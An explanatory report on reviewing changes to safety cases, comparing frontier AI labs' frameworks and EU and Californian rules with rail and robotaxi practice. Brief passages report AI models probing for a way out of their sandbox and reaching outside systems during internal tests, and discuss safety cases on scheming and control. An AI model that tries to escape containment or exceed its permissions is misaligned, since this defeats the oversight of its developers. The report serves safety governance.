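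Google DeepMind regularly tests its models against "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next test is below the dangerous level, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). If a model reaches the threshold, senior governance bodies review and approve a response plan, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes. Since September 2025, DeepMind's framework has also called for safety case reviews before some large internal deployments. The framework doesn't appear to have a separate trigger for new permissions.

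The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a company to update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. One example in the code is a model gaining access to additional tools. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside them.

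California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Giving an existing model a new password may not count as a substantial modification. The law's rules on internal use are stronger. A developer must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and must send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

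| Rules | Do they cover new permissions for an existing model? | Do they cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if access to sensitive assets becomes extensive | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, if the change undermines earlier safety reports | Yes, for important agents |
| Google DeepMind | Not explicitly | Yes, for some large deployments |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Not always |
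| California's SB 53 | Not explicitly | Yes |

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU and Californian rules. The framework covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight, as it was with OpenAI's long-running model.

A wider set of triggers would not have prevented all three of the summer's incidents. OpenAI evaluated its model before internal use, but the evaluations missed the problem. Anthropic had no change to report because nobody knew the internet was available. AISI's internet setting had not changed, and it belonged to an outside tester, so a developer's own list of triggers might never have included it. Companies also need realistic tests, checks that each setting is what they think it is, and regular reviews of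 old permissions.

Organizations that run AI agents also need someone with the authority to withdraw permissions. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could reduce it. They stress that companies may have such a role without disclosing it. OpenAI and AISI both stopped their agents quickly once they saw a problem, AISI within an hour.

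### Safety cases before training continues

An agent can cause harm before anyone deploys it. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and reward its successes. For an agent, those tasks can involve real tools and networks. Training changes the model continually, so an assessment from the first week may no longer be accurate by the fourth.

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began work on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The run restarted on 28 August. In September, OpenAI reportedly proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training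 run could continue.

Such a rule would treat part of a training run as a boundary change. For example, a company might have to stop when the model became able to work unsupervised for a day instead of an hour, and show that its sandbox and monitors were still adequate. Its value would depend on who chose the stopping points and who could reject the safety case, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished run has a strong reason to accept a weak argument for finishing it.

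In a safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six external reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. They praised its clarity, but couldn't tell whether it covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind didn't specify whether that meant one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

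A safety case that doesn't specify which tools the model has is hard to use for change control, because nobody can tell whether a new tool invalidates it. The reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, particularly as developers are trying to improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks.

The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to two software failures that involved no deception. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, the faulty software had direct access to important systems, so a safety case for an agent needs to cover its permissions as carefully as its abilities.

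### An ODD for general-purpose AI

Car engineers can describe where a robotaxi may drive, but a general-purpose model might be used for tasks as different as writing poetry and managing a server. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design, not a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

Her ODD for AI has five categories: the field of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could occur, legally protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at risk. She lists 17 fields of use, including law and human health. Assessors look for hazards in each combination. For example, a skin cancer classifier trained mostly on white patients might miss cancer in other patients.

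Khlaaf wrote the proposal in March 2023, when most people used language models to produce text, and it suits that use best. Her categories don't explicitly include running time, credentials or permission to act without approval, though she encourages developers to add their own categories. Unless they add these, two coding agents could have the same operational design domain (ODD) even if one could only suggest changes and the other could install them on every customer's computer.

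Nobody can list everything an open-ended agent might do. A person who asks an agent to "improve our website" doesn't know which steps it will take, because people use agents to avoid working out the steps themselves. OpenAI makes a similar point about testing: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

But an ODD doesn't have to list tasks. A robotaxi's ODD specifies roads, speeds and weather, and leaves the manoeuvres to the software. An agent's ODD could specify which files it may change, which websites it may visit, how long it may run and which actions need approval. The coding agent's ODD might restrict it to one codebase, block internet access, limit each run to four hours and require an engineer to approve every edit. An administrator can enforce most of these limits without knowing how the agent will fix any particular bug.

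Listing an agent's permissions works only if each one is narrow. A single permission for "internet access" lets an agent contact almost any organisation in the world. Reviewers can examine a list of 20 approved websites, though even an approved site may let an agent publish code or send messages.

An agent can also do harm within its permissions, for example by giving bad medical advice or writing faulty code that an engineer approves. Assessing each use, as Khlaaf proposes, is better suited to these hazards. Developers would therefore need both kinds of limit, and the resulting ODD would apply to one deployed agent rather than to the underlying model. A company that used the same model in 50 agents would need 50 ODDs, although agents with similar permissions could share much of the evidence.

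OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, whereas robotaxis don't search for gaps in their map of permitted streets. An agent's safety case therefore needs stronger evidence that the system will stay inside its operational design domain (ODD) than a robotaxi's does. Developers would have to test the barriers against the most capable model they will contain, for at least as long as that model will be allowed to run.

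## Taking one boundary change through review

Suppose a company runs 100 robotaxis on city streets at up to 45 mph, with an attendant in each car who watches the road and can press a stop button. The company wants to use freeways at up to 65 mph and remove the attendants, without changing the cars or their software. It has to classify the change, find out which evidence the change affects, replace that evidence, and convince an independent reviewer that the new service is safe enough.

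### Classifying the change

European railways have a general test for whether a change needs a full review. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lists six criteria for deciding whether a change is "significant", the rail equivalent of a major change. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2015 without changing the criteria. The regulation still applies, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*. The regulation doesn't cover road vehicles, but its criteria suit them just as well.

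| Criterion | Freeways at 65 mph | No attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure: the credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system | A crash at 65 mph, with about twice the collision energy | The same crashes, with one barrier fewer |
| Novelty, for the industry or for the company | Other companies do this, but this one never has | The same |
| Complexity | Merging, fast lane changes and few safe places to stop | Remote staff take over several of the attendant's jobs |
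| Inability to monitor the change and intervene | Cars record speed and braking, but severe crashes are too rare to show a trend | The company loses the attendants' reports of odd noises and near misses |
| Inability to go back | Staff can remove freeways from the map in minutes | The company may have to hire and train new attendants |
| Earlier changes that the company judged not significant | Night service, added last year | More cars per remote assistant, also since last year |

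The regulation has no scores or pass mark, so the company proposing the change uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (Jovicic, Gracey and colleagues, 2021) explains that a company may class a change as significant on one criterion alone. Either part of the robotaxi plan would be significant on its own.

The answers also depend on how the company makes the change. If it dismisses every attendant on the first day, it can't reverse the change for months, but if it keeps 30 of them, it can put attendants back in some of the cars the next morning.

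A company that classes a rail change as significant must follow the regulation's full risk process and have an independent body assess the work. Otherwise, the regulation requires only a record justifying the decision, although Jovicic and colleagues stress that the company must still control the risks. They add that the company may have to revise its decision as the design develops. For example, the robotaxi company might first plan to have remote staff watch every car continuously, and later drop the idea to save money.

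Companies have an obvious reason to avoid the full process. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025), a paper from the EU's rail agency, reports that companies concentrate on showing that a change is not significant instead of properly assessing its risks. An earlier review by the agency found that fewer than 5 percent of changes were significant. Most changes to a railway may really be small, so this doesn't prove evasion. But the significant changes were mostly technical, and companies often don't know how to apply the criteria to operational and organisational changes. Removing the attendants is such a change, so a company would be more likely to misclassify it than the rest of the plan.

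Michiels and Spanhoff suggest that a scoring matrix might make decisions more consistent, but they advise against numerical thresholds because companies might misapply them. Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, has deleted from its guidance a chart for applying the criteria because it showed only one possible approach and was confusing. A fixed list like California's would settle the question of freeways immediately, but the six criteria are more useful for the question of attendants, who aren't on that list.

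### A 60-metre test and an 85-metre stop

The engineers begin by changing the context at the top of the safety case to include freeways, 65 mph and no attendant. They then work down through the claims that inherit this context. One of them is that the car detects a stationary obstacle in time to stop. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

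If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, then at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) it travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 34 metres while braking, for a total of 44 metres. At 65 mph (29.1 metres per second), it travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and 70 metres while braking, for a total of 85 metres. A 44 percent increase in speed therefore increases the stopping distance by 94 percent.

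The original safety case contains tests in which the car reliably detected stationary objects 60 metres away. That is 16 metres more than the car needs to stop on city streets, but 25 metres less than it needs on a freeway. A car that first detected a stopped lorry at 60 metres would hit it at about 39 mph. The tests could support a speed limit of at most 54 mph, with no margin.

Suppose new tests show that the same sensors reliably detect objects at 100 metres. The margin on a dry freeway is then 15 metres, about what it was in the city. But if rain reduces the deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 99 metres to stop and the margin falls to 1 metre. The company could ask for a lower speed limit in the rain, such as 55 mph, at which the car would stop in 73 metres.

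The new tests also need to include objects that may be found on a freeway, such as a strip of lorry tyre lying flat in the lane. The city tests might have used pedestrians and parked cars instead.

### Evidence that depended on the attendant

The engineers do the same for the other evidence and consider the two changes separately. In the table, "void" means the evidence can't support the new claim, even if the results are still correct for the old service.

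| Evidence for the city service | Freeways at 65 mph | No attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Test that passengers can't open a door while the car is moving | Stands | Stands |
| Detection of stationary objects at 60 metres | Void | Stands |
| Braking tests from 45 mph | Repeat from 65 mph | Stands |
| Test that the car stops in its lane after a sensor failure | Void, because stopping there may cause a crash | Repeat, with nobody on board to help passengers |
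| Study of how quickly remote assistants respond | Repeat, because waiting is more dangerous | Repeat, because assistants will get more calls |
| Study of how quickly attendants press the stop button | Repeat for any trial with attendants, because the car travels further before they react | Void |
| 2 million miles without a serious injury | Void, because none of the miles were on freeways | Void until engineers reanalyse it |

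The mileage record is the easiest to misjudge because it measures the car with an attendant, not the car alone. Suppose attendants pressed the stop button 400 times during those 2 million miles. Engineers replay each event in a simulator and find that the car would have coped by itself in 390 cases and hit something in the other 10. The car alone would then have had about one collision every 200,000 miles. This estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, so the engineers also have to show that the simulator reproduces events whose outcome they know.

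Attendants may also have prevented accidents without touching the button, for example by telling passengers to fasten their seat belts. The cars don't record this, so the company has to ask the attendants what they do during their shifts.

### Methods of impact analysis

An engineer can check seven items by hand. A real safety case may contain hundreds, and researchers have proposed several ways to automate part of the checking.

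With Jaradat and Graydon's version tags, described earlier, a program could also trace a change through several steps by searching the inputs behind each input. In the robotaxi's case, a braking test feeds the calculation of stopping distance, which feeds an estimate of the collision rate. If the braking result changed, the program would flag both the calculation and the estimate. Jaradat and Graydon illustrated the idea on part of the safety argument for a heavy-vehicle fuel gauge, an example system from their earlier research. They had no working tool, so they couldn't measure how many affected items it would miss or how many false flags it would raise.

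Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a method that starts from the environment instead. Engineers at this German research institute link each element of an ODD to the safety requirements and analyses that depend on it. They also group elements under general concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", so they can compare two ODDs. A pedestrian on a city crossing and a motorist stranded beside a freeway would both belong in that group. When engineers add the motorist, the program can point them to the existing requirements for pedestrians, but they would still have to notice that 60 metres is no longer far enough.

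The institute has a prototype of the program that finds affected requirements. It says it tested and refined its approaches in publicly funded and industry projects on automated vehicles and mobile robots. This is more practical experience than Jaradat and Graydon had, but the institute gives no results, and the same page advertises its services.

A program could also rebuild the safety argument after a change. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues present a tool they built that works from a mathematical model of a robot and a list of properties the robot should have. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list, the tool rechecks the model and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. For changes after deployment, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain,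 then choosing which evidence to replace first based on its cost and its importance for safety.

They demonstrated the tool on an imaginary patrol by a nuclear inspection robot. Engineers still have to add some of the links by hand, and they leave automated impact analysis to future work. A rebuilt argument can also be misleading. If someone forgot to change 45 mph to 65 mph in the robotaxi's model, the tool would produce a tidy argument for the wrong speed. A reviewer should therefore check the model's assumptions before reading the argument.

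UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, has had more commercial use. Its latest edition appears to be the third, from March 2023. In safety argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) class it with approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. A company could therefore follow the standard and use any of these methods, or trace the change by hand. Aurora, a US developer of driverless lorries, has drawn on the standard for its safety case. That suggests companies find it usable, but it doesn't show how reliably engineers who follow it find every claim that a new ODD affects.

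Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend writing down specific reasons why a claim might be wrong, which they call *defeaters*. For the claim that the robotaxi detects obstacles in time, one defeater might be that the vehicle in front hides a stopped lorry, then swerves out of the lane at the last moment. The robotaxi might then have 50 metres left, whatever its sensors' range. A program that only traces old evidence would probably miss this hazard if no city test had covered it.

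### Separate trials

The company should try the two changes separately before combining them. If it made both at once and hard braking doubled, it would struggle to tell whether the freeways or the missing attendants were responsible. It could run three trials:

1. freeways with an attendant
2. city streets without an attendant
3. freeways without an attendant, if both of the other trials succeed.

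Every trial on a public road changes the safety boundary, so each needs its own approval, which can be limited to a few cars and a short period.

Attendants make the freeway trial safer but can hide the car's mistakes. Testers should therefore count every use of the stop button as a failure unless a replay shows that the car would have coped. The attendants also offer less protection than they did in the city, because the car travels further before they can react. If an attendant takes 1.5 seconds to press the button, the car travels 30 metres at 45 mph but 44 metres at 65 mph. It makes sense to start the trial in dry weather and light traffic.

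Success in the separate trials wouldn't prove that the combination is safe. Suppose a car breaks down on the hard shoulder and a frightened passenger gets out beside fast traffic. In the freeway trial an attendant would have told the passenger to stay in the car, and in the city trial the passenger would have stepped onto a pavement. Only the combined service has this problem, so the third trial should begin small too.

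#### When to stop a trial

Before a trial begins, the company should decide what will stop it, because once it is under way people will have money and reputations at stake. Some events should cause an immediate pause, such as a collision that injures someone or a failure to detect a stopped vehicle within 85 metres when nothing was blocking the view.

More common events need a numerical limit. Suppose cars usually brake hard 10 times in 5,000 miles, and the company pauses the trial after any 5,000-mile period with 19 or more hard brakes. If hard braking is no more common than usual and each event is independent, chance alone would cause a pause after only 0.7 percent of periods. If hard braking has doubled, the trial has a 62 percent chance of pausing after the first period and an 85 percent chance by the end of the second.

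With a limit of 15 events, the company would have a 90 percent chance of catching a doubling in the first period, but it would pause unnecessarily about 8 percent of the time. The lower limit seems better for an early trial because a few days' delay is minor compared with another 5,000 miles in a car that may be dangerous.

### Independent approval

Under the rail regulation, an independent assessor examines both how the company applied the risk process and the results. The assessor can be a person or department within the company, provided they meet the regulation's requirements. Normally, the company itself then accepts the change based on the assessor's report. According to the European Commission's introduction to the regulation, the national safety authority has to intervene only where other EU rules require it, such as when a vehicle needs a new authorisation.

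A robotaxi company shouldn't have the final decision on a change of this size. A regulator that relies on a company's staff can miss a lot, as happened when Boeing had a unit certifying its own aircraft.

Independence also doesn't guarantee a useful review. Michiels and Spanhoff report that CER, an association of European railway companies, complained that assessors often cover whether a company applied the method correctly but write too little about the results. In the robotaxi's case, such an assessor might confirm that the engineers had calculated the stopping distance and run detection tests, without checking whether any of the test objects was as small as a strip of tyre.

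Michiels and Spanhoff want companies to involve the assessor as soon as they class a change as significant. An assessor who sees the plan for the freeway trial early can ask for smaller test objects before the company has driven thousands of miles. But someone who helped shape a plan may find it harder to reject the result, so a different person should probably make the final recommendation.

If the trials succeed, the approval should contain limits that match the evidence. For this company, they might be:

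- named freeways, at up to 65 mph in dry weather and 55 mph in rain
- no more than 12 cars per remote assistant
- only software versions that still detect the test objects at 100 metres
- a list of events that require the company to close the freeway service.

The regulator could also approve some later steps in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. One such step could be adding a similar freeway after the same tests.

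### Monitoring and rollback

Jovicic and colleagues point out that operational and organisational changes need closer monitoring in service, to check that the safety measures work in practice. The most useful measurements directly test a claim in the safety case. For example, each robotaxi can record the distance at which it first detects a stopped obstacle. If the typical distance falls from 110 metres to 90, staff can investigate before anything has gone wrong. But a car can't record an obstacle it never detected, so staff also need to look for hard braking, swerves and obstacles that only other cars reported.

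The company also needs a rollback plan, meaning a tested way to return to the earlier service. It can quickly close the freeways on the map, but after six months and several software updates, the old city tests may no longer apply to the version in the cars. The company has to keep testing each update for city streets with attendants, even while it isn't running that service. The attendants it has kept also need regular shifts, or they may be slow to press the button when the company calls them back.

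### Tightening a boundary in an emergency

A company can usually tighten a boundary much faster than it can widen it. When it closes the freeways, the cars return to streets where it already has safety evidence, and a false alarm costs it only some fares, but if it opens a freeway by mistake, someone may die. A manager on duty should therefore be able to close the freeways immediately and explain the decision afterwards, but opening them should require a review.

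Tightening the boundary can still create new hazards, particularly for cars already on the freeway. Suppose 40 of the 100 cars are on the freeway when the manager orders every car to stop. Some may stop in a traffic lane. If each of the 40 needs a minute of help and four remote assistants are on duty, the last cars will wait nine minutes for help.

Slowing the robotaxis down may also be dangerous. If a robotaxi is limited to 45 mph in 65 mph traffic, cars approach it from behind at about 9 metres per second. For the same reason, the company can't rely on its old 60-metre tests and drive at 54 mph.

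Sending the cars onto city streets may also increase the risk. Suppose streets have twice as many injury crashes per mile as freeways, and a 10-mile freeway trip becomes 12 miles on streets. The trip would then have 2.4 times as many expected injury crashes. Passengers would be safer if the company kept using freeways while it investigated, unless the suspected fault makes freeway driving more than 2.4 times as risky. Injuries on freeways may be worse, which would lower that threshold.

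The company should therefore assess a few emergency restrictions in advance, so that the manager only has to choose one:

- **No new freeway trips.** Cars finish the trips they have started. This suits a fault that seems minor or uncertain.
- **Leave at the next exit.** At 65 mph, a car 5 miles from an exit needs less than 5 minutes. This suits a fault in detecting stopped vehicles.
- **Stop in the nearest safe place.** This suits a fault that could make the car lose control at any moment.

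Reopening the freeways widens the boundary again. If the alarm was false, the existing approval should still cover the service. If engineers changed the software to fix a real fault, they need to show that the repair works and that the new version still passes the old tests. If nobody has found the cause, the freeways should stay closed.

### Catching a series of small changes

Suppose the company had asked for the extra speed in five steps of 4 mph instead. The regulator requires a full review only if a change increases the stopping distance by more than 20 percent.

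| Speed limit | Stopping distance | Increase since the previous step | Increase since the last full approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 44 m | | |
| 49 mph | 51 m | 16% | 16% |
| 53 mph | 59 m | 15% | 34% |
| 57 mph | 67 m | 14% | 53% |
| 61 mph | 76 m | 13% | 73% |
| 65 mph | 85 m | 12% | 94% |

If the regulator compares each step with the previous one, the company reaches 65 mph without a full review. The third step takes the stopping distance past 60 metres, so the detection tests no longer support the safety case. If the regulator instead compares each step with the last full approval, the second step triggers a review, while the old tests still just cover the new speed. California now measures speed increases this way.

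The sixth rail criterion applies the same principle to all kinds of change. The company has to consider a new change together with recent safety-related changes that it judged not significant. The European Commission adds in its introduction that the company should count every such change to the same part of the system since it last applied the full risk process or since the regulation entered into force, whichever is later.

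Counting only changes to the same part could miss some combinations. Night service, a higher speed and busier remote assistants affect different parts of the robotaxi operation, but all can contribute to the same crash. Five changes that each raise the expected harm by 10 percent together raise it by 61 percent. The company should therefore compare the whole current service with the one the regulator last fully approved.

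The comparison depends on good records of the small changes. Jovicic and colleagues cite a survey by the EU's rail agency suggesting that a large majority of companies have no formal risk assessment for the changes they class as not significant. Such a company can list its changes but can't say how much risk each one added. Michiels and Spanhoff suggest involving the independent assessor once a year rather than for each change, partly to reduce costs. An annual review could also catch accumulated changes that nobody thought worth reporting, though major changes would still need their own assessment before they took effect.

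A full review should reset the starting point only for what it examined. If the regulator approves the freeway service without looking at remote assistance, the company should still compare its current number of cars per assistant with the number in the previous full approval.
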